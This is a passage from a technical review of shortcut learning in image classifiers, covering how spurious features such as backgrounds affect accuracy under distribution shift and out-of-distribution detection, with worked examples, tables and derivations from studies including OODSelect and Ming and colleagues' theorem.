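A rising line doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Suppose the core features give a network evidence of average strength $m$ for the correct class, with random variation of size 1, and a spurious feature adds $s$ when it agrees with the label and subtracts $s$ when it disagrees. If the feature always agrees in familiar images and always disagrees in shifted ones, the two probit accuracies are $m+s$ and $m-s$. A network with $m=1$ and $s=0.5$ gets 93.3% of familiar images right and 69.1% of shifted ones. Raising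 $m$ to 2 gives 99.4% and 93.3%. Networks that differ only in $m$ therefore lie on a rising line, although all of them rely on the shortcut. Networks that differ only in $s$ lie on a falling line. For example, reducing $s$ from 0.5 to 0 with $m=1$ brings both accuracies to 84.1%. The direction of the line depends on how the models differ from each other, and the harm from a shortcut they all share appears in the gap between familiar and shifted accuracy.

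Miller and colleagues found some evidence of such a shared bias. They took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 and its newer reproduction, without training them on CIFAR-10. The two accuracies were closer to equal for these networks than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from patterns specific to the CIFAR-10 training set. Some of the drop remained, so the new images are probably also harder.

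Some shifts gave no clear linear relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Adding noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that varied across pixels in the same way as the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features can even make the relation negative. A network that fits mislabelled images has to use something other than the core features, and whatever it uses may matter little on familiar images but cause errors on shifted ones.

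### OODSelect and the images where the ranking reverses

A shifted test set may contain some images on which better models do better and others on which they do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging over both kinds conceals failures caused by spurious features. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, including convolutional networks and transformers, and recorded which shifted images each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of $S$ images on which ordinary accuracy and shifted accuracy have the lowest possible correlation. It gives each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

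$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{selected}}\right) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The researchers used 60% of the models to select images, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% to measure the result. They counted a relation as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

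| Shifted images | Correlation, all images | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects, new photo collection (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
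| Wildlife, new camera (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using it doesn't change their conclusions, but it is positive for the largest subsets of the sketches and the hospital 5 tissue. The reversal is much clearer in the X-rays, where both correlations were −0.99 in a subset of 30,000.

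Such subsets are less surprising when they are found by searching for them, and their size is especially easy to misread. Suppose a weaker model classifies 60 of 100 shifted images correctly and a stronger one 70. Both are right on 50 images and both wrong on 20, only the stronger is right on another 20, and only the weaker is right on the other 10. Removing the 20 images that only the stronger model gets right leaves 80, of which the weaker model gets 60 right and the stronger 50. The ranking is now reversed on 80% of the original images, although the weaker model does better on only 10 of them. Similarly, with thousands of models, images that all of them get right or all get wrong can enlarge a subset with little effect on the correlation.

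According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This refers to average accuracy over the selected patients, so the best models did not necessarily do worse on each of them.

Chance is a less likely explanation. A search through random errors could find images that the weaker models happened to get right, but the pattern would then disappear in models that the search had not used. Instead, the pattern persisted in those models, even when they came from different families of architectures than the models used for the search, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues also compared the hardest images, on which the correlation was mostly near zero. This comparison is less informative,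 since we would expect a correlation near zero if almost every model fails on almost every image. They did not test the selection on new images, so the results do not show whether new images of the same kind would also reverse the ranking.

The cause of the reversal is harder to establish. In Terra Incognita, OODSelect tended to select images of bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and to leave out those in the centre of a daylight picture. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images had one group of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% overall. The share with medical devices, which include the drains that Murali and colleagues studied, also differed. These differences are consistent with shortcuts, but nobody tested whether removing a drain from an image or changing the lighting would change the models' predictions.

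Vision-language models, which had not been trained specifically on the familiar images, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images in the five datasets reported. This suggests that the reversal depends on what models learn from a particular training set, though the vision-language models' own training data may have included some of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging. In the published abstract, they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

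### Frequency shortcuts

Some cues are hard to see in a photograph. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Widely spaced stripes, or low frequencies, represent gradual changes in brightness, and closely spaced stripes represent edges and fine texture. A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

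In 2023, Wang and colleagues at the University of Twente looked for such sets by removing one frequency at a time and measuring how much the network's loss rose. This can miss frequencies that substitute for each other. If either of two patterns is enough to identify a frog, removing just one has little effect. The method would also have taken an estimated 354 days on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to about eight days by testing frequencies in groups. They divided the spectrum into large blocks, made many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and measured the loss on images rebuilt from each selection alone. They kept the best for each class, divided those into smaller blocks and searched again. Six rounds left about 5% of the frequencies ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$). On a ten-class subset of ImageNet,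 the model still classified at least 60% of the filtered images correctly in six classes, compared with two classes for the earlier method.

The most extreme case in the full ImageNet was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary test images of this class but 94% of the filtered ones, so the discarded 95% of frequencies had made recognition harder. However, this measure counts only images that belong to the class, so a filter that gave any photograph a mesh-like pattern would also score highly, even if the network relied on other information in ordinary images. The mesh is also part of the object, as skin is part of an elephant, so this frequency shortcut is not strictly a spurious feature.

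These patterns help when the shifted images preserve them. Wang and colleagues compared classes with and without frequency shortcuts. Networks did better on the shortcut classes than on the others in ImageNet-V2 and in ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects but keeps much of the texture. On hand-drawn sketches, the two groups scored about the same. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and toys, networks did worse on the shortcut classes, although they had done better on them in ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. This reversal shows that the shortcut classes are not simply easier.

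A network can also use a frequency shortcut without ignoring other features. Of the four models tested, a compact transformer had the most shortcut classes. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as ResNet-50's (80.6% and 80.1%), but it classified 57.7% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50. The two models differ in architecture, so the shortcuts may not explain this difference.

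### Predicting failure from familiar images

It would be useful to identify a vulnerable network before it meets shifted images. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs in the penultimate features of familiar images. The features of each class form a cloud of points. To measure how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds, the researchers draw a random vector $t$ and find one *anchor point* in each cloud, the point that matters most for separation in relation to $t$. They put the anchor points in the rows of a matrix $A$, with a minus sign for classes on one side of the boundary, and split it into the average anchor points $A_0$ and the deviations from them $A_1$. They then compute

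$$a = (At)^\top (AA^\top)^{\dagger} At, \qquad b = (A_1t)^\top (A_1A_1^\top)^{\dagger} A_1t$$

$$c = (A_1t)^\top (A_0A_0^\top + A_1A_1^\top)^{\dagger} A_1t$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. With averages $\mathbb{E}$ over many random vectors and ways of dividing the $P$ classes, the two measures are

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{P}, \qquad \Psi_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[a]}$$

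The *effective dimension* $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions of variation within a class that matter for separating it from other classes. If the classes form unrelated spherical clouds, it equals the dimension of the spheres. The *effective utility* $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1, and falls when a network reduces variation within a class without making the classes easier to separate. It approaches 0 as every cloud shrinks to a point.

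All else equal, a lower effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it predicted worse performance on other tasks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained a new final layer on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Among networks with similar ordinary accuracy, those with higher dimension and utility usually did better. The researchers also compared two published versions of each of 20 networks trained on ImageNet. In the 126 comparisons where the measures yielded a prediction of which version would do better on a new dataset, the prediction was correct 92 times (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

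These results concern new classes that the network learns with a new final layer. When Chou and colleagues tested the original networks on corrupted images of known classes, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor of performance, though it was not reliable for every corruption. For shifted inputs, their study therefore supports accuracy on the line more than a geometric warning sign. They suggest that low values of the geometric measure reflect shortcut learning, because the network depends on fewer features, but they did not measure reliance on any particular spurious feature.

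### When ensembles help

Şimşek and colleagues found that shifted test sets contain more images with high confusion scores, and that this accounts for much of the loss in accuracy. An *ensemble* averages the class probabilities of several networks trained from different random weights. Averaging helps with many of these images because the networks make different errors, but it helps less when a cue leads the networks to agree on one wrong class.

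In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied how easily networks could learn such a cue. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs and gave each digit its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so the background always revealed the label in training. In the test images, each digit appeared on backgrounds from another digit's set. The table shows results for LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained with squared error.

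| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | above 91% | little further gain |

Averaging changed little when there were few backgrounds, because every network could memorise which digit went with each. Single networks already relied mostly on the digit when there were many backgrounds. At eight backgrounds per digit, the networks evidently learned the shortcut to different degrees. The share of images classified according to the background fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble, and most of the gain in accuracy came from adding a second network. These percentages compare a single network with the averaged answer, so the individual networks in the ensemble may have relied on the background just as much.

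The benefit of averaging networks depended heavily on the training loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the largest gain was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit. At eight backgrounds, training with cross-entropy instead of squared error lowered the score by 33.1 points for a single network and 51.1 points for the ensemble. Using more weights in one network sometimes worked better than averaging. At 16 backgrounds, a single larger network scored 25.4 points higher than an ensemble of two smaller ones with a similar total number of weights. Hidayat did not test ordinary photographs, where backgrounds rarely predict the label perfectly.

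### When a shortcut costs accuracy

The effect of a shortcut on shifted images depends on whether the cue agrees with the label, is absent or misleads. In the earlier example with $m=1$ and $s=0.5$, the network is right on 93.3% of images where the cue agrees, 84.1% where it is absent and 69.1% where it misleads. A network with the same core evidence that ignored the cue would score 84.1% in all three cases. If the cue is always present, the shortcut improves overall accuracy when the cue agrees with the label in more than 62% of the shifted images. A network that uses the shortcut can therefore score higher on a shifted test set than one that ignores it, even though it loses 15 percentage points on the images where the cue misleads.

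Stronger core evidence reduces that loss. With $m=3$, a misleading cue lowers accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.4%. The effects of several misleading cues can still add up, as they did in UrbanCars.

The calculation assumes that the network learned the core features as well as it would have without the spurious feature. A spurious feature that is easy to learn can prevent this, as it often did in the stacked images that Murali and colleagues used. When the spurious feature is missing, a network that also learned the core features performs nearly as well, but one that learned only the spurious feature performs at chance.

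## The view that detection fails because the network learned the wrong cue

A spurious feature that barely lowers accuracy on known classes can do more damage when the class is new. A network can still use the beak and feet to recognize a duck on a lawn, but the only sign of a waterbird in a picture of a boat on a lake is the water. A network that treats water as strong evidence may classify the boat as a waterbird with high confidence, and a detector that uses the network's output will then accept the boat as familiar. If this is why detection fails, a network that relied on core features should also be better at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Ming and colleagues made this case in 2021 with a model of the data, experiments on three datasets and a theorem.

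### Spurious and non-spurious inputs

Their model describes an image as

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

where $z_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the core features, $z_e$ for the spurious features, and $\tau$ for the process that turns both into pixels. The core features depend on the label $y$. The spurious features depend on the *environment* $e$, which is water or land in Waterbirds. Training images have labels from a set $\mathcal{Y}$ and environments from a set $\mathcal{E}$. An unfamiliar input has a label $\bar{Y}$ outside $\mathcal{Y}$, and its environment may be old or new:

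$$x_{\text{spurious}} = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_e),\; e \in \mathcal{E} \qquad\quad x_{\text{non-spurious}} = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_{\bar{e}}),\; \bar{e} \notin \mathcal{E}$$

For a network trained on Waterbirds, a boat on a lake is a *spurious OOD input* and a cat in a living room is a non-spurious one. The cat would be spurious for a network trained on dogs photographed indoors.

The definition does not mention correlation strength. At $r=0.5$ the background carries no information about the label, but the boat still counts as a spurious OOD input because its background occurs in the training set. Such inputs resemble the training images more than other unfamiliar images do, so they should be harder to detect even for a network that hasn't learned a shortcut. To show that a shortcut causes the failure, researchers have to vary the correlation and see whether detection changes.

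### Detection at different correlation strengths

Ming and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet, which they then trained on three versions of Waterbirds, with four runs for each. Their spurious OOD inputs were water and land scenes from Places, which also supplies the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Their non-spurious inputs were photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and two collections of other scenes (LSUN and iSUN). The table gives FPR95 for the energy score, with the standard deviation across runs.

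| Unfamiliar images | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land scenes (spurious) | 59.89% ± 12.40 | 74.22% ± 13.12 | 74.39% ± 12.50 |
| iSUN scenes | 19.69% ± 10.66 | 43.22% ± 12.50 | 57.40% ± 15.54 |
| LSUN scenes | 22.60% ± 12.08 | 43.30% ± 16.66 | 52.68% ± 13.70 |
| House numbers | 15.32% ± 5.05 | 25.53% ± 8.11 | 43.89% ± 23.80 |

The networks accepted more of the water and land scenes as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.7, but almost no more after that. Chance could explain the 14-point rise, since the standard deviations were about 12 points over four runs, which makes the standard error of the difference about 9 points. Accuracy on the known birds fell only from 96.9% to 94.7% between the weakest and the strongest correlation, so it would have been a poor indicator of the change in detection.

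Even without any correlation ($r=0.5$), the networks wrongly accepted about 60% of the water and land scenes. They accepted 74% at $r=0.9$, so the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of those failures. Detection of the other unfamiliar images worsened more, by 29 to 38 points, although those images do not share the training backgrounds.

A shared background can't explain why house numbers became harder to detect, but a shortcut could still have this effect by lowering the scores of some familiar images. If a network relies on the background, a minority image such as a waterbird in a forest contains conflicting evidence and may get a low score. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with artificial data. If these low-scoring images make up more than 5% of the familiar test images, they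 lower the FPR95 threshold, and more unfamiliar images of every kind will pass as familiar.

The AUROC figures fit this explanation for the step from $r=0.5$ to $r=0.7$. FPR95 for the iSUN scenes more than doubled, but AUROC barely moved, from 91.88% to 91.81%, which suggests that the change was mostly among the lowest-scoring familiar images. For the water and land scenes, AUROC fell from 88.54% to 80.98%, so these scenes did become harder to tell from familiar images in general, as the wrong-cue view predicts. The pattern reversed between 0.7 and 0.9, when AUROC fell by only about one point for the water and land scenes and by nine for iSUN. Separate scores for majority and minority images would show whether the threshold effect was real, but Ming and colleagues did not report them.

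Their experiment with coloured digits gives clearer evidence. The known classes were zero, associated with red and purple backgrounds, and one, associated with green and pink. The spurious OOD inputs were other digits on the same four colours. They define $r$ here as the probability of each single colour, so their values of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 correspond to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 under the earlier definition. As $r$ increased, FPR95 rose from 5.40% to 13.5% and then to 30.45%, with standard deviations of 1.81, 1.90 and 10.42 points. The first increase is about six times its standard error. The networks detected nearly all the new digits when colour was uninformative, so the correlation accounts for more than four fifths of the failure at the highest strength.

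The CelebA experiment shows that some spurious OOD inputs are hard to detect, but it does not show that the correlation is the cause. In the grey-hair task, the spurious OOD inputs were photographs of bald men. FPR95 was 71.28% for the bald men, compared with 5.63% for house numbers, 17.35% for iSUN and 18.85% for LSUN. None of the other three is a collection of faces, so bald men would probably be the hardest group for any classifier of faces. When Ming and colleagues lowered the correlation strength from about 0.8 to 0.7, FPR95 for bald men fell by only 1.1 points, to 70.18%, well within the variation between runs. They did not lower the correlation further because too few training images would have remained.

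### The class assigned to an empty landscape

Ming and colleagues also looked at which class the networks chose for unfamiliar images. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. These scenes contain no birds, so the networks must have used the background, or something correlated with it. On CelebA, the networks classified 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, in line with the correlation between grey hair and men. But baldness and grey hair both become more common with age, so signs of age in the face could have produced the same result.

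The predicted class does not show how confident the network was. If a water scene produces logits of 0.1 for waterbird and 0 for landbird, the network calls it a waterbird, but with a probability of only 52%, and a detector based on that probability would flag it. A network would classify nearly all water scenes as waterbirds whether its preference for water was slight or strong. The 93.9% therefore shows that the background influenced the output, but the comparison between correlation strengths is better evidence that the background caused the detection failures.

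### How a background can produce a confident answer

The theorem explains how the background alone can make a classifier confident. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, with $\eta$ the probability of $+1$. Ming and colleagues assume that both kinds of feature follow normal distributions whose averages depend on the label:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I) \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

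The classifier uses the core features and one direction $p$, of length one, in the space of background features. The strength of the background signal is then $s = p^\top z_e$, which has an average of $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and a variance of $\sigma_e^2$. To find how strongly a value of $s$ favours $+1$ over $-1$, divide its probability density under one label by its density under the other and take the logarithm:

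$$\log\frac{\exp\!\big(-(s-p^\top\mu_e)^2/2\sigma_e^2\big)}{\exp\!\big(-(s+p^\top\mu_e)^2/2\sigma_e^2\big)} = \frac{2\,(p^\top\mu_e)\,s}{\sigma_e^2} = 2\beta s, \qquad \beta = \frac{p^\top\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

The squares cancel, so the evidence grows in proportion to $s$. The same calculation for the core features gives $2\mu_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{inv}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$. The two kinds of feature are independent once the label is known, so their evidence adds up:

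$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)} = \frac{2\mu_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + 2\beta s + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Now replace the bird with an unfamiliar object whose features $z_{\text{out}}$ are at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The first term becomes zero, and only the background and the class frequencies remain. To find the background signal that produces a given confidence $c$, set the left side to $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ and solve for $s$:

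$$s = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

A solution exists for every $c$ between 0 and 1. This proves the theorem that, for any level of confidence short of certainty, some unfamiliar input reaches that level through its background alone.

Suppose that $\beta = 1$, the classes are equally common and the variance is 1. A confidence of 99% then requires $s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 99 \approx 2.3$. For backgrounds that go with class $+1$, the signal has a mean and standard deviation of 1, so about one in ten exceeds 2.3. The average background gives a confidence of 88%. If the core features are equally informative, about 42% of the familiar images in that class reach 99%. Familiar images score higher on the whole, but an unfamiliar object on a familiar background can easily score as high as a typical familiar image.

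Ming and colleagues also show why a classifier might keep such a cue when its training data come from several environments, each with its own $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$. Suppose one environment has background averages of $(1, 0)$ and another $(0, 2)$, both with a variance of 1. The direction $p = (0.894, 0.447)$ gives $\beta = 0.894$ in both, so the best weight for this signal is the same in each. Such a direction exists whenever the environments' averages are linearly independent, which requires at least as many background features as environments. Training methods that favor cues with a constant meaning can therefore keep this one, and Ming and colleagues found that several such methods barely improved detection. If the classes are equally common and the background signal is stronger relative to its noise than the core signal is, a classifier that uses only the background can make fewer errors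 than one that uses only the core features.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the theorem, each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, regardless of the others. This holds for a linear classifier on the two sets of features, but a convolutional network can combine features in other ways. For example, it could learn to count water as evidence only when the picture also contains a bird. It would then give neither class a high probability for a picture of an empty lake.

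The theorem does not include the correlation strength $r$, so it does not directly predict the effect of raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9. It also concerns probabilities, whereas the Waterbirds table uses the energy score, which depends on the overall level of the logits as well. High confidence on a water scene therefore does not guarantee a high energy score.

The assumption that the new object contributes nothing matters a great deal. The table compares the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability for a classifier that uses the background and one that ignores it, using the values from the example and placing the new objects on backgrounds typical of one class. In the second row, the new objects' contributions to the core evidence average zero but vary as much as those of known objects within one class.

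| Core evidence from the new object | Classifier uses the background | Classifier ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 72% | 100% |
| Zero on average, but variable | 67% | 64% |

If the object contributes nothing, a classifier that ignores the background gives every unfamiliar image a probability of exactly 50%, and detection is perfect. If the object's contribution varies, ignoring the background no longer helps. A boat's bow might look slightly like a duck's breast, or its mast slightly like a heron's neck, and a classifier that attends only to shape would respond to both. Ming and colleagues extend the theorem to objects whose features are random and unrelated to the labels, but still leave out the core term. A trained classifier would multiply those features by the same weights as any others, so the term would be zero only on average.

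The theorem also does not cover feature-based scores. An object can differ greatly from all known birds in a direction perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$ without changing the predicted probability. A difference of five standard deviations in that direction adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. A detector that measures distance in feature space could therefore flag an image that the classifier labels with 99% confidence.

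### Five detection scores compared

Ming and colleagues tested five scores on the same kinds of networks: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, ODIN and a score based on Gram matrices. ODIN is output-based. It divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the image in the direction that raises the highest probability, then takes the maximum softmax probability. The Gram score is feature-based and uses the products of pairs of feature maps to measure which features are active together. Each cell in the table gives the FPR95 for spurious OOD inputs, then the average FPR95 for other unfamiliar images. The correlation strength is 0.9 for the digits, 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA.

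| Score | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.0% / 3.2% | 74.7% / 47.5% | 83.7% / 22.6% |
| ODIN | 38.1% / 1.9% | 77.3% / 34.1% | 81.1% / 11.5% |
| Energy | 30.5% / 7.7% | 74.2% / 37.4% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0% / 0.04% | 69.4% / 0.8% | 78.8% / 2.3% |
| Gram | 4.3% / 0.05% | 58.3% / 0.7% | 81.2% / 3.1% |

Every score accepted far more spurious OOD inputs than other unfamiliar images. The feature-based scores detected nearly all of the other images, but their results on the spurious ones varied by dataset. They did much better than the output-based scores on the coloured digits and somewhat better on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the energy score had the lowest FPR95, but the Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher AUROC than the energy score (83.1% compared with 82.0%).

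On the digits, the maximum softmax probability accepted ten times as many new digits as the Gram score did. The networks' features must therefore have contained information that separated the new digits from zeros and ones, but the output did not use it. In this task, "learned the wrong cue" is a better description of the output than of the whole network.

The features learned from CelebA also fit the simplest version of the view poorly. When Ming and colleagues projected them onto a two-dimensional map, grey-haired people and others formed two clusters, and men and women were well mixed within each. The bald men lay between the clusters and partly overlapped them. If the network had substituted gender for hair colour, the bald men should have been among the grey-haired people, and men should have been separate from women. But such a map distorts distances, so the bald men could be closer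 to the known faces than they appear, or further away.

### Why outputs and features fail differently

The wrong-cue view explains failures of output-based detection more easily than failures of feature-based detection. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) therefore gives a separate explanation for each. It calls spurious features "nuisances" and spurious out-of-distribution inputs "shared-nuisance" inputs.

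They argue that when the correlation is strong, the output can depend mainly on the background. A boat on a lake then produces nearly the same output as a duck on a lake, whereas a picture with an unknown background may produce a different output and be easier to flag. Detection should therefore get worse as the correlation strengthens, and in their experiments output-based detection of shared-nuisance inputs did get worse, sometimes falling to an AUROC of 50% or less.

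Feature-based detection changed much less with the correlation but was poor throughout. Zhang and Ranganath attribute this to background information that the features contain whether or not it predicts the label. They note that this information would do no harm if the detector had the exact distribution of the familiar features and the features contained everything needed to tell new objects from old ones. In practice, the detector has to estimate the distribution, and if a boat differs from the known birds in only one feature, a small error in the estimate for that feature can hide the difference. A difference spread over many features is easier to detect.

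Extra background features can worsen detection with the Mahalanobis distance even when the estimates are exact. Suppose an unfamiliar object lies three standard deviations from the centre of a class in one feature. With that feature alone, AUROC is about 97%. Adding 100 independent background features that vary in the same way in familiar and unfamiliar images brings the squared distance of a familiar image to about 101 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. The unfamiliar object raises that average by only 9, so AUROC falls to about 67%, although the features still contain the same information about the object.

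Under this explanation, the wrong-cue view does not require the network to use the background to classify. A network can learn the core features and give the background no weight in its output, but still have features that make a boat on a lake look familiar. The explanation also fits the earlier evidence on feature contamination, in which networks learned background features that had no relation to the label.

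However, the explanation for outputs does not fully account for the results at $r=0.5$. The background does not predict the label there, so the output should not depend on it, but the energy score accepted about 60% of the water and land scenes. The networks may have responded to the background anyway, as feature contamination would predict. They may also have picked up patterns in these scenes that resemble parts of birds, since every training image contained a bird.

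Feature-based detection has had mixed results on Waterbirds. Ming and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did better than the output-based scores, but Zhang and Ranganath found that it could do worse, even with strong correlations. Part of the reason is that Zhang and Ranganath computed distances from the penultimate features only, while Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers. Combining layers requires some unfamiliar images in advance to set each layer's weight, and these may not be available in practice.

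The CelebA figures differ because Zhang and Ranganath used blond hair instead of grey hair as the known class. On Waterbirds, the results also depend on the random seed used to generate the dataset. It determines which scene appears behind which bird, so two datasets with the same $r$ can differ in difficulty. Some figures are still close. With the energy score at $r=0.7$, standard networks had an AUROC of 82.1% in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments and 81.0% in Ming and colleagues'. Both studies found that spurious OOD inputs are harder to detect than other OOD inputs and that output-based detection gets worse as the correlation grows.

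### Empty scenes and two-class tasks

The boat on the lake illustrates the theory well, but it isn't typical of the test. The spurious OOD inputs for Waterbirds are landscapes without a bird, while the training images are landscapes with a bird pasted onto them. The test therefore measures whether a detector registers that the bird is missing. The bald men similarly lack the hair that defines both known classes. Only the coloured digits replace the old object with a new one.

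An empty landscape comes closest to the theorem's assumption that the unfamiliar object contributes no evidence. A network that used only the bird's shape might do well on such landscapes and still accept boats. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that looks for the bird directly. A network labels each pixel as background or as part of a known class, and the detection score uses only the pixels in known classes. This method detected 98.97% of the birdless scenes, compared with 23% to 42% for the five scores that Ming and colleagues tested. The result supports the claim that attending to the background does harm, but a method can pass this test by checking whether the picture contains a bird, even if it cannot tell a new kind of object from a known one.

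The same bias can cause the opposite error, in which a detector rejects a known object in a new setting. Kaur and colleagues argue that this can happen because detectors inherit the limits of the training set. For example, if a classifier is trained to distinguish sitting birds from flying ones, its detector should accept a bird sitting on snow, even if all the sitting birds in training were on trees. FPR95 does not reveal this error unless the familiar test images include such birds, because researchers set the threshold using the familiar images they have.

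The number of classes also affects how much a background can raise the network's confidence. Suppose water raises the logit for one class from 0 to 2 and leaves the others at 0. With two classes, the highest probability is 88%. With 100 classes, it is only 7%, because the other 99 classes share the rest. Networks trained on many classes usually learn larger differences between logits, so the contrast is smaller in practice, but two-class tasks probably exaggerate the harm that one cue does to output-based scores. Zohrabi and colleagues, who criticise Waterbirds and CelebA as too small and unrealistic, found that output-based scores did relatively better in tests with 24 and 100 classes. When they repeated the comparison on Waterbirds, raising the correlation strength from 0.5 to 0.9 generally made detection worse, more so for output-based scores than for feature-based ones.

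## The view that a classifier never learns what sets new classes apart

A network can fail to flag a new class even when the training data contain no obvious shortcut. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of the test images correctly. But when they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a two-dimensional projection, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

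Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck. A filter that responds to any furry animal lowers the training loss about as much as one that responds only to cats, so training does little to make the network learn how cats differ from dogs. The network could fail to learn this difference even if it used only core features of cats.

Li and colleagues argue that the problem affects every detector that relies on an ordinary classifier. Training compares the known classes only with each other, so the outputs indicate which known class fits best, not whether any of them fits. An output-based score measures how uncertain the network is about the label, and a feature-based score measures how unusual the features are, but neither is the probability that the image shows a new class.

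The example does not rule out a shortcut, though. People photograph cats and dogs in many of the same places, such as on sofas, where airplanes and trucks do not appear, so the network may have relied on those backgrounds as well as on fur.

### Properties that every training image shares

The argument is easier to separate from shortcuts when a property is the same in all the training classes. Every image in a collection of chest X-rays is an X-ray, so a network doesn't need to represent that fact to tell one disease from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a theorem about this case. They divide an image $x$ into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, such as the general look of an X-ray, and assume that the two are independent. They also assume an idealised form of training, which finds the internal representation $z$ that minimises

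$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

while keeping all the information needed to predict the label $y$. Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the value of predicting the label against the cost of storing information about the image. Storing the domain features raises the cost without improving the prediction. The best representation therefore has $I(x_d;z)=0$, which means that it contains nothing about the domain.

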